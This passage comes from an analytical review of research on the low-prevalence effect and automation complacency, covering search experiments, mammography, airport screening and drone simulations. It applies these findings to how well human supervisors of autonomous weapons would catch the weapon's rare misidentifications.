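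Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably causes misses partly by making minds wander and partly more directly. Taken literally, the winning model implies that prevalence affects neither misses nor mind wandering, but they do not draw that conclusion, which would contradict two decades of experiments.

This reading has a weak point. The 10% group reported more mind-wandering than the 50% group on displays that contained a T, but not clearly more on displays without one. If long empty stretches make people's minds wander, the difference should show up on the empty displays, which made up nine-tenths of what the 10% group saw. Perhaps finding a T pulls people's attention back to the task, so those who have just found one tend to say they were concentrating. Misses would then lead to reports of wandering, as well as wandering leading to misses. The experiment can't separate the two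 effects because the researchers didn't control when the volunteers' minds wandered.

Dewis and colleagues point out, however, that the questions themselves may have kept people alert. If so, the experiment understates the effect of mind wandering. The volunteers also had a new display to deal with every few seconds. A supervisor who waits an hour between engagements has far more opportunity to drift off, so mind wandering could well matter more at a console than it did in the experiment. An officer can at least do something about it, for example by shortening shifts.

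### Scenes that keep moving

Most of these experiments used still pictures that stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered. *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (Paavola and Moore, 2025) contrasts standard search studies with the task of lifeguards, who watch a continuous scene for rare events. Supervisors in the veto form are often in the same position, because the picture keeps changing and they act only when they see something wrong.

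In a simple test of this in the 1960s, the psychologists Colquhoun and Baddeley showed people arrays of circles at a fixed pace and asked them to respond only when one circle was slightly larger than the rest. People were more likely to miss a larger circle when such circles were rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that medical screening differs from such experiments because the image stays in view until the reader moves on. A weapon's console can resemble either, depending on how soon the weapon fires.

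Becker and colleagues, some of them at a US Navy submarine medical laboratory, compared still and moving displays. In their first experiment, 193 people looked for a T or an L among 24 similar shapes. Some saw 240 still displays for six seconds each. Others watched shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key only when they spotted the target. A target was present in either 40% or 10% of the six-second periods, and nobody received feedback.

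Averaged over still and moving displays, people found 48% of the common targets and 44% of the rare ones. They found the fewest, 37%, when the targets were rare and moving. As far as the researchers could tell, the gap between common and rare targets was about the same for both kinds of display. If people missed rare targets mainly because they quit early, the gap should have been smaller in the moving display, where they couldn't end a search by answering "no".

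In the second experiment, each person looked for both Ts and Ls, one of which appeared in 40% of periods and the other in 10%. Half of all periods therefore contained a target, but people still missed more of the rarer letter, and they found only 33% of the rarer letters that moved. Frequently stopping a weapon for ordinary reasons, such as a lost video link, may therefore do little to keep a supervisor ready for a misidentification.

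Becker and colleagues proposed an activation threshold to explain these results. Before people examine an object, the visual system gives it a rough score for how much it stands out and how much it resembles the target. People look closely only at objects that score above the threshold. If rarity raises the threshold, people examine fewer objects, both in still pictures and in displays where shapes drift past. In a still picture, this also makes them finish sooner, so they appear to have a lower quitting threshold.

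The proposal fits the data, but the experiments were a weak test of it. The effect of prevalence was only about five percentage points in each experiment, so a real difference between still and moving displays could have gone undetected. The researchers also did not track eye movements, and some volunteers at home may have "quit" by looking away from the screen. The practical result is better supported than the explanation. People miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, even if the display, like a veto console, never requires an answer.

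The moving displays also changed how people searched. Volunteers mostly found targets in the upper middle of the screen, as if they had fixed their eyes there and waited. They raised false alarms in 2% of the periods without a target, compared with 19% for still displays in the first experiment. So they missed more targets largely because they demanded more evidence before reporting one.

### How feedback changes the effect

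Volunteers in the 2005 experiment learned after each answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each answer increased the shift in criterion by about 0.97, more than half the size of the average shift. Feedback after a whole block of answers had no clear effect, but all the evidence on it came from a single publication. People learn from feedback how rare the target is, so someone who answers "no" 50 times and hears "correct" each time soon stops expecting a target.

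In some tasks, taking feedback away reverses the effect, so that people report targets more readily as targets become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people coloured dots and asked, without giving feedback, whether each one was blue. As the researchers gradually cut the share of dots from the blue half of the range from 50% to 6%, people began to call purple dots blue. In similar experiments, people came to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and harmless requests as unethical when unethical ones became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned them about it and paid them to resist.

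In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues then reproduced both effects in the same people. Fifty-one volunteers judged whether dots were blue while the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10%. They called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. Sensitivity hardly changed either way.

In Lyu and colleagues' explanation, people who get no feedback can track only their own answers. Someone who has almost stopped saying "blue" may suspect that they have become too strict, and relax their standard. With feedback, people can also track their mistakes. When blue dots are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, so people become stricter to avoid them.

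The reversal is less dependable outside such simple tasks. Without feedback, Song and Wolfe's drivers still raised their threshold for calling something a hazard as hazards became rare, though by 0.13 instead of the 0.30 seen with feedback. In *Hip fracture or not*, a study of diagnosis, novices became more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts became less willing, though the statistical evidence for this difference was modest.

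Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, used a task that resembles a weapon supervisor's more than most search tasks do, because viewers did not have to hunt for a target. Each picture showed one white blood cell for two seconds, and the viewer judged whether it was a blast cell, a possible sign of leukaemia. When blast cells fell from 50% to 20% of the pictures, both the 25 novices and the 21 medical professionals became stricter about calling a cell a blast cell if they received feedback, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed its criterion reliably.

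### What a supervisor learns about past strikes

Supervisors often learn whether a strike was a mistake only weeks later, if ever. But they differ from the volunteers who received no feedback, most of whom did not know how rare the targets were. A supervisor knows, at least roughly, that the weapon seldom errs, because its reliability is the reason for fielding it.

Knowing that targets are rare can produce the low-prevalence effect by itself. The blood-cell paper describes an earlier study by Trueblood and colleagues, who announced the share of blast cells before each block of pictures and gave no feedback. Novices and experts both became stricter about calling a cell a blast when blasts were rare. Such knowledge probably also explains why Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed 31% of the rarest tools without feedback, because a message on the screen told them how common tools would be before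 each set of 200 displays.

Supervisors may also take a lack of complaints as confirmation that the weapon was right. After 300 strikes without a complaint, a supervisor may count 300 correct engagements, including any in which the weapon hit the wrong truck and nobody checked. Supervisors learn even less about their vetoes, because people seldom inspect a spared object and report back. None of these experiments reproduces this imbalance in feedback. The closest case is a group of Song and Wolfe's drivers who were told only about their misses. Their threshold rose by 0.23, which is closer to the 0.30 rise with full feedback than to the 0.13 rise with none.

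Some supervisors get quick feedback on the weapon's decisions. The crew of a ship's gun, for example, may see within seconds whether an incoming missile has exploded. The laboratory evidence suggests that a long run of feedback confirming the weapon was right would make them less willing to call an error.

Supervisors could still widen their idea of an error in some cases, especially where the category is vague. There may be no definite answer to whether a man with a radio is taking part in the fighting, as there is to whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. A supervisor who has vetoed nothing for a month might begin to doubt vague cases that once seemed clear, and would then catch more errors and also make more wrong vetoes. But a supervisor who knows that the weapon is reliable can attribute a month without vetoes to that reliability, so the ordinary low-prevalence effect seems more likely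 at most consoles.

Training can set supervisors' criterion before they start work. In the blood-cell experiment, novices who began with feedback had a strict criterion by the end of that part, when blast cells were rare. When they then judged pictures without feedback, half of which showed blast cells, their criterion averaged about 0.9, compared with almost exactly zero for novices who had started without feedback. It did not noticeably loosen over 120 pictures. The professionals did not adjust either. Supervisors who train on a simulator with realistically rare errors and instant feedback might stay just as strict in a setting where the weapon errs far more often.

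## Records of professional screeners and of extremely rare items

Most volunteers in laboratory searches have little training and lose nothing by missing a tool or a letter, whereas radiologists and airport screeners train for the job, and people can die when they miss something. If skill or real stakes removed the low-prevalence effect, a well-trained weapon crew would have little reason to worry about it.

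### The same cancers at work and in a test

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. Radiologists who read these women's X-ray images (mammograms) are looking for something about as rare as the errors of a weapon that is wrong once in 300 engagements.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read. Nobody reported noticing a test case. Nine months after that phase, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one test of about three hours. The first two rows below are the study's results, and the last two follow from the usual formulas.

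| | Clinical work (about 1% cancers) | Test (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed at work were visible. Each was found by at least one of the six readers in the test, and seven were found by all six. As in the laboratory, the clearest change was in the criterion. The difference in sensitivity is small enough that it could be due to chance.

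The two settings differed in more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder for patients who seem real. But radiologists in a test know that a needless recall won't frighten anyone, and that alone could make them more willing to recall patients. The sample included only 50 cancers, so the true miss rate at work could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. A cleaner experiment would be very hard to run, since radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms.

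Other studies of medical images mostly agree. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites work in which readers found a smaller share of blood clots in the lungs and of wrist fractures when these were rarer. In a laboratory study discussed by Evans and colleagues, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change how well readers could separate diseased from healthy cases. But when they reanalysed the data, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as would be expected from a shift in criterion.

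Real stakes do seem to affect how readily people flag cases. By the formula for the best criterion, someone who flags cases as readily as these radiologists did, when only 1% are cancers, is acting as if a missed cancer were about 80 times as bad as a needless recall (or about 270 times, if they went by the usual rate of 0.3%). Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, searching for tools at 2% prevalence, acted as if a false alarm were the worse mistake. The radiologists still missed more of the cancers at work than in the test, but they missed far fewer than someone who treated both mistakes as equally bad, who by the formula would miss nearly all of them.

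Flagging this readily would be a serious drawback in supervising a weapon. If a weapon erred once in 1,000 engagements, a supervisor who matched the radiologists' clinical figures would catch 70 of the 100 errors in 100,000 engagements but wrongly stop about 20,000 attacks. A hospital can tolerate a high rate of false alarms because a recall only leads to another examination.

### Airport screeners

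In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 new officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that runs airport checkpoints, as part of their final evaluation after training. The officers searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth, half contained one, and the officers learned after each answer whether it was right. They found a larger share of the threats in the fourth block than in the first three.

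Feedback and practice changed along with prevalence, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from prevalence alone. But these officers had strong reasons to do well, and they still did worse when threats were rare and they got no feedback, conditions that many weapon supervisors will face.

Results from new officers might not apply to experienced ones. Security Magazine reported a simple shape-search test in which students were 82% accurate and took an average of 3.86 seconds per display, while TSA officers were 87% to 88% accurate and took more than six seconds. Among the most experienced officers, those who spent about the same time on every display did best. Experience seems to make officers more patient and consistent, which should help keep them from ending a search too early. But the comparison did not vary how rare the shapes were.

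Experience may help less when the task doesn't involve searching. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also fail to detect fake IDs when fakes are rare. They had to judge each case a match or a mismatch, which is closer to checking a weapon's label than searching a suitcase is.

The most alarming figures on airport screening come from covert tests, in which testers try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. Police Magazine (2007) reported that screeners missed fake bombs or bomb parts in 75% of 70 tests at Los Angeles and 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare. A failure rate of 95% became public in 2015, and the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed it in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*. Researchers sometimes cite that figure alongside laboratory results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*,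 for instance, mentions it together with the 30% from mammography as a sign that people have difficulty with rare targets.

The 95% figure is poor evidence about the effect of rarity, because nobody ran the same tests with common threats for comparison. Testers also hide things on purpose, and an item strapped to someone's body never appears on the X-ray screen, so a failed test may reflect a weak scanner or a careless pat-down. The records have been unreliable too. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2016) that the TSA had questioned the earlier results of one of its two covert testing programmes, whose pass rates were probably too high. Results also depend heavily on the kind of test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, working screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the threat images that software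 inserted into X-ray images of real bags.

Schneier had argued that screeners need not catch everything, because a decent chance of arrest is enough to deter a terrorist. That reasoning does not apply to supervisors of weapons, because the possibility of a veto does not make a classifier less likely to err.

### Items that appear less than once in 600 bags

Unlike these studies, the baggage-screening game includes items almost as rare as the errors of a very reliable weapon. Players of the game, a smartphone app called Airport Scanner, search simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for any of 78 prohibited items, from oversized bottles to dynamite. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of these searches.

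Players found common items 92% of the time, but found only 27% of the 30 rarest items, each of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Across this range, detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect fit). When an item becomes ten times rarer, its detection rate therefore falls by about the same number of percentage points whatever its starting frequency, until detection gets close to zero. This fits the prediction of signal detection theory that a drop in frequency from 2% to 0.1% matters a great deal.

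Errors that occur once in 1,000 engagements are as rare as those 30 items, and particular kinds of error would be rarer still. If the weapon made ten kinds of error equally often, a supervisor would meet each kind once in 10,000 engagements. Mitroff and Biggs point to the same problem in mammography. Cancer appears in about 0.5% of cases, but one of its signs, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05%.

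Half of the bags in the game contained something prohibited, as Mitroff explained in Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013). Players often answered "yes", so they had no long empty stretches in which to get bored or fall into the habit of answering "no". Mitroff thinks they missed rare items because they gave low priority to things they hardly ever saw. A weapon's supervisor would have both that problem and the long empty stretches, so in this respect the game may understate the difficulty.

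In other respects, the analysis may overstate the effect of rarity. Players face no real consequences for missing dynamite, and many may never have learned what the rarest items look like. The analysis also compares different items with one another, not the same item at different frequencies. If the rarest items were also the hardest to recognise, some misses caused by that difficulty would be wrongly attributed to rarity. Becker and colleagues' experiment with common and rare letters avoided most of that problem and found a much smaller effect, though their rare letter was far more common than the game's rarest items.

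The game is good evidence that detection keeps falling as items become much rarer than the 1% or 2% at which most experiments stop. But it doesn't show how far detection would fall for a trained person who was looking only for wrong targets and cared about finding them, so the 27% figure is not a forecast for weapon crews.

### When the computer's mark is missing or wrong

Screeners increasingly work with software that marks suspicious areas, which makes their job closer to a supervisor's. The software can mark healthy tissue or leave a cancer unmarked, and each mistake resembles a weapon's misidentification in one way. When the software marks healthy tissue, the screener has to reject a false detection, as a weapon's supervisor would. An unmarked cancer is closer to a weapon's error in its odds, because the software is nearly always right when it marks nothing and the screener has to notice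 the exception.

Of the two, unmarked cancers have been studied more at low prevalence. In earlier experiments that Kunar summarises, volunteers found more cancers with the software than without it when it marked the right place. When the mark was in the wrong place or absent, they missed many more cancers than people without the software. Drew and colleagues, using letters instead of mammograms, found that a wrong mark hurt performance more when targets were rare than when they were common. Kunar attributes this to over-reliance on the software.

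Kunar then tested whether it matters when people see the software's marks. Volunteers saw 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of them with a cancer. In the first experiment, the software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 and left 20 unmarked, so about 3% of unmarked images contained a cancer. Volunteers missed fewer cancers overall when they searched each image before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. When they could choose whether to see the marks, they did so on only 34% of the images.

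If the weapon can wait, a console could copy the better arrangement by showing the picture before the word "hostile", though this might not work as well in practice. Kunar also cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which readers who knew they would see the software's results afterwards looked at less of the image on their first pass, perhaps because they relied on the software to catch what they missed.

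In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) found that people relied too much on cancer-detection software even when it showed a line of text beside the mammogram instead of eye-catching boxes on the image. Their four experiments had about 150 volunteers in total, and each used 300 images with 30 cancers, of which the software flagged 20 and missed 10. Volunteers missed fewer cancers when the text was definite ("Cancer Present" instead of "Cancer Likely") and when it appeared only as an alert, without a "Cancer Absent" message on the remaining images. A weapon that puts a confident label on everything it proposes to attack is more like the version with a message on every image.

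The evidence on false marks is less consistent, partly because the older software was wrong so often. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the computer's marks, which gave them plenty of practice at overruling it. The supervisor of a reliable weapon gets little such practice, because almost every proposal deserves approval.

The results are more worrying when experts have reason to trust the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures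 were 82% and 46%.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of brain scans with nine readers and 20 cases. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called 7 of 30 readings unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable with or without it. Readers can even be more skeptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person.

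Machine errors were common in all the experiments whose error rates are given here. Patterson and Kunar's software was wrong on a third of the images, and Dratsch's supposed AI was wrong on 12 of the last 40. A supervisor whose weapon has been right 900 times in a row has much more reason to trust it than the radiologists had after ten correct suggestions, and would probably overrule it less.

### Time for a second look

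Airport screeners control their own pace. When Speed, Silva and colleagues planned an experiment for the TSA (*Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, 2015), they assumed about ten seconds per bag. An officer who is unsure can stop the belt, run it backwards, ask a colleague or send the bag for a search, so a moment's inattention does not have to lead to a miss. Officers also worked at the X-ray screen for only 30 minutes at a time, with about an hour between sessions. The operator of a drone circling over a road may be able to do most of this, but the crew of a ship's gun can do almost none of it during an attack.

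Ten seconds of looking does not eliminate the effect of rarity, since radiologists and volunteers miss rare targets even with unlimited time. The effect also persists when people look only very briefly. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) reports the road-video experiments that Song and Wolfe reanalysed. The clips lasted about one and a half times as long as people typically needed to reach 80% accuracy, yet drivers missed rare hazards more than twice as often as common ones. None of these studies compared short and long looks at the same rare targets, so we can't tell from them whether haste increases the effect of rarity or only adds misses of its own.

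Adding a second person helped in experiments that Kunar describes. Two people who searched the same mammogram together became more sensitive, while two who searched it separately were less affected by the shift in criterion. Breast screening is also repeated, so a cancer missed on one mammogram may be found on a later one while it is still treatable. An attack on the wrong vehicle can't be undone, so any second look has to come before the weapon fires.

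The professions also differ in what happens after a "yes". When a radiologist or screener flags something, a second person checks it more closely, and that person sees real cancers or knives far more often than the first. A supervisor's veto usually ends the matter. Where there is time, an armed force could let the supervisor answer "hold" instead, which would delay the attack while someone else examined the object. Doubting the weapon would then mean a few minutes' delay rather than a lost target, so supervisors could do it on weaker evidence.

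## Experiments on people monitoring reliable automation

In automation experiments, a program does a job such as watching gauges or searching video, and a volunteer has to notice when it fails. This resembles supervising a weapon more than radiology or baggage screening does, because the volunteer is looking for a machine's mistakes. But in most of these experiments the program fails far more often than a reliable weapon would.

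### Two failures in forty minutes

In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory had 73 people monitor three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Of the participants, 34% correctly identified the miss and 67% correctly identified the false alarm.

A miss occurs when the machine overlooks a target, and a false alarm when it reports a target that isn't there. A weapon's misidentification is a false alarm, because the weapon proposes to attack something that is not a valid target, so the 67% catch rate for the false alarm is the better guide to how often a supervisor would catch one. People probably found the false alarm easier to catch because the machine had pointed to something they could check. The 34% rate for the miss may still matter when the evidence of an error is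 something the weapon failed to mark, such as a school bus next to a marked truck, because the supervisor then has to notice it unprompted.

With 73 participants, the true detection rate for the false alarm could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 77%. Each person had only one chance to catch it, so the experiment can't show whether everyone catches about two errors in three or some people catch nearly all and others very few. That difference would matter to an armed force choosing its supervisors.

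The failures also came closer together in time than a reliable weapon's would. Participants met one every 20 minutes on average. A supervisor who reviews 120 engagements an hour, with a weapon that errs once in 1,000 engagements, would meet an error about every eight hours.

Participants trusted the automation less after they detected a failure and more when they did not detect one, even if one had occurred. If trust also reduces checking, a supervisor who lets one wrong target through becomes less likely to catch the next. A commander who asks crews how well the weapon works may also get the most favorable reports from the crews that have noticed the fewest of its errors.

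The researchers also tracked participants' eye movements. Those who caught the false alarm had a more complex scan pattern in the two minutes centred on it than those who did not. Those who caught the failures also looked at the central sensor feed more often and for longer. The more thorough scanning may have been a result of catching an error rather than the cause, because half of the two-minute window came after the failure, and someone who has just spotted a mistake has good reason to look around for more.

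Foroughi and colleagues recommend measuring operators' state in real time and giving them individual help. Eye-tracking could also ease the problem of unobserved effort in the contracting model, because it records where supervisors look even when there is no error to find, although it does not record whether they notice anything.

### One unreliable display among three

An earlier experiment by the same group seems to suggest that reliability hardly matters. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people monitor three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Everyone worked under both low and high workload.

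Participants detected about the same share of failures on all three displays, although the worst display failed six times as often as the best. They detected fewer when the workload was high. They also overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms, which is close to the two-to-one ratio in the 2021 experiment.

The eye-tracking data may explain why reliability made so little difference. People divided their attention roughly equally among the three displays, and the researchers concluded that people had a single level of trust in the whole system. If the displays were equally busy, the system was wrong about one time in six, often enough to keep people on guard. Their distrust of the other two displays would then have made them watch the most reliable one more closely than if they had judged it separately.

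In 2021, by contrast, all three feeds were nearly perfect, so participants had little reason to distrust any of them. The two results are therefore compatible. The 2019 result doesn't show that a supervisor whose weapons are all reliable would stay alert, because every participant in that experiment also had unreliable automation to monitor.

It does raise the possibility that one poor drone in a team would keep its supervisor alert to errors by the good ones. Becker and colleagues' letter searches count against relying on this, because their volunteers missed more of the rarer letter even though the other appeared often. The results may differ because a T looks nothing like an L, while a failure on one automated display looks much like a failure on the next. If so, the poor drone would keep the supervisor alert only to the kinds of error it makes. The supervisor might also start to distrust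 the good drones and veto more of their correct attacks.

### Flight simulators and complacency

Much of this research began with pilots, whose cockpits were becoming more automated. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the program missed.

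For some participants, the program detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group showed what the researchers called complacency, catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions the program missed than the second group did.

The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, so the result does not show that reliable machines make people careless. Some of the constant-reliability programs failed often, so people can evidently settle into a routine even with a machine that is consistently mediocre.

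"High" reliability in these experiments can also be quite low for a weapon. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2004 experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson with the same three kinds of task. The better program caught 87.5% of malfunctions and the worse one 56.25%. A weapon that misidentified one object in eight would probably fail its trials.

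Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people who only monitored the program and did not have to fly. These participants detected its failures very efficiently, regardless of its reliability. This is the most encouraging result for armed forces, which could relieve a weapon's supervisor of all other duties. But it probably depends on failures being common enough for people to expect them. Participants in the 2021 experiment also had a monitoring task, with three feeds to watch, and a third of them missed the false alarm.

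In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made failures much rarer, giving each participant one automation failure to catch in a 30-minute session. Some participants did a simple visual watch-keeping task, some monitored one complex display, and some monitored that display while doing other tasks.

The people with the simple task and those with several tasks were more likely to detect the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. Those with several tasks also did worse than when they watched for engine malfunctions under manual control. The people who had only the complex display to monitor did equally well early and late, perhaps because that task was demanding enough to hold their attention without overloading them. If so, a weapon's supervisor would do best with a single console that gives them something to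 think about, rather than a screen showing only "hostile" and a countdown.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies of how reliability, task complexity, trust and experience affect monitoring, reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring a display for failures. In the second study, they had to catch a single automation failure over three sessions. Both studies also appear in Bailey's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004).

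Bailey found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Participants trusted more reliable systems more, and those who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. Their monitoring of highly reliable systems also got worse as they gained experience. People who spend hours with a machine that almost never fails mostly learn to expect no failures.

Bailey's participants did worse when the monitoring was complex, whereas people in the 1996 experiment who had only a complex display to watch still performed well. The most likely explanation is that Bailey's participants were also flying by hand, so a demanding display competed with flying for their attention.

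Most of the people in these experiments were not professionals, but a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices. It also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish complacency from automation bias, which leads people to miss problems that an imperfect decision aid fails to report and to follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. For example, a supervisor might approve a misidentified target because the weapon recommended it. They argue that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias.

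### Simulated drone control

Drone simulations involve decisions closer to those of a weapon's supervisor, but again with machines that fail often. In one, 131 psychology students each supervised four drones for two hours. Sixty times during the session, a photograph of terrain with two to seven tanks in it joined a queue. Software had put red squares around the tanks it classified as hostile and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the opposite. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in dimensions and gun-barrel length. The software was right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% for the other.

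Students with the better software made more correct decisions, as expected when people often follow the software's advice. Their accuracy declined during the second hour, but less than the other group's. Students with the poorer software held steady for about 45 minutes, got worse for an hour and then recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because they could see on the map that the mission was nearly over. In standard vigilance experiments, most of the decline comes within the first 20 to 30 minutes. After 45 minutes, both groups also let more photographs expire unopened, which would mean no attack with a weapon of the approve form.

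The tired students agreed with the software's recommendations about the tanks less and less often, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more. They may have stopped taking the advice into account because evaluating it had become an extra chore. A tired supervisor may therefore not always approve a weapon's attacks automatically, and may even veto correct ones by ignoring what the weapon has detected. But even the better software was wrong in about one case in eight, so the students had more reason to doubt it than the supervisor of a reliable weapon would.

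Wilson and colleagues, at a US Army medical laboratory, tested 22 drone operators in the Army's simulator for Shadow and Gray Eagle aircraft. A target-identification program alerted the operator whenever it detected a target, and the operator had to check whether one was there. The program was 90% accurate for one group and 70% accurate for the other, and its errors were all false alerts.

The experiment was meant to produce two groups with clearly different levels of trust for use in later research, but the difference in the programs' accuracy was not enough by itself to do this. Fatigue seemed to matter. The most tired operators trusted the accurate program more, and the inaccurate one less, than their fresher colleagues did. The evidence for this is weak because 22 people divided between two programs and three levels of fatigue leave, on average, fewer than four people in each combination.

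Professional operators can also trust a reliable machine too little. Wilson and colleagues give the example of Army operators who refuse to use the Shadow drone's highly reliable automatic landing system and instead land it by hand, which requires a long checklist and leaves more room for human error.

*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance, Workload* (2025) describes an experiment with 20 students who steered by hand while automation handled up to three other tasks. In each six-minute trial with failures, some or all of the automation stopped working for one, two or three minutes. More frequent and more extensive failures increased the students' workload, reduced their trust and worsened their own performance, although some of these effects levelled off. The experiment tested how people cope when automation breaks down, so it provides little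 evidence about whether they would notice a rare mistake.

The same paper cites a more relevant experiment, in which trained pilots monitored automation while flying the final descent of a simulated lunar landing. The more often the automation failed, the better the pilots became at identifying its failures, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. But more failures also gave the pilots more practice at diagnosing them, which could explain the improvement.

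### Recruiters with a better AI

Dell'Acqua tested his model of AI quality and human effort by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. A random subset of the recruiters received recommendations from an algorithm. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* (quoted in Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*) that the recruiters had to judge each applicant's mathematical ability. The data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare the recruiters' judgements with real scores.

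According to a book extract on the website Big Think, recruiters with a better AI made worse judgements than those with a weaker one. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve over time. Those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and critical, and got better at working with it.

This is worse than predicted by the simple model in which attention takes effort, because the recruiters seem to have reduced their checking so much that it more than cancelled the improvement in the AI. They may have overestimated the AI, since it must still have made a fair number of mistakes for the people who followed it blindly to do worse.

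If weapon supervisors behaved like the recruiters, a more accurate weapon could hit more wrong targets than a less accurate one. This is unlikely for a very reliable weapon, because uncaught errors can't outnumber the errors it makes. Suppose a weapon errs once in 20 engagements and its supervisor catches 90% of the errors, so five errors per 1,000 engagements go uncaught. A weapon that errs once in 1,000 engagements would hit fewer wrong targets even with no supervisor. The recruiters' result is more relevant to moderate improvements. If the error rate fell from one in 20 to one in 30, a drop in the catch rate from 90% to 80% would be enough to let more errors through.

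In other work, people have overruled a good AI too often. One researcher described an experiment to MIT IDE, a centre that studies the digital economy. Fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, which suggests they gave its answer too little weight.

The recruiters' mistake is like a supervisor missing a weapon's error, and the fact-checkers' is like a supervisor vetoing a correct attack. Carelessly overruling a reliable weapon has almost no benefit. If the weapon made 100 errors in 100,000 engagements, a supervisor who vetoed 1% of them at random would stop about 999 correct attacks and catch about one error.

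### Separating rarity from trust, workload and time

Few of these experiments can separate the effect of rare failures from the effects of trust, workload and time on watch. The table lists how often the machine failed in each experiment and what else could have affected the result.

| Experiment | How often the machine failed | What else could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Foroughi and colleagues (2021) | Twice in 40 minutes for everyone | No comparison with common failures |
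| Foroughi and colleagues (2019) | 5%, 15% or 30%, depending on the display | Everyone saw all three displays |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Low, high or alternating | Constancy made the difference; so did having other tasks |
| Molloy and Parasuraman | Once for everyone | Number of tasks and time on watch varied |
| Bailey | Varied, down to realistic levels | Trust rose along with reliability |
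| Tank photographs | 13% or 40% | Better software also lowered workload |
| Wilson and colleagues | 10% or 30% | Fatigue differed; few participants |
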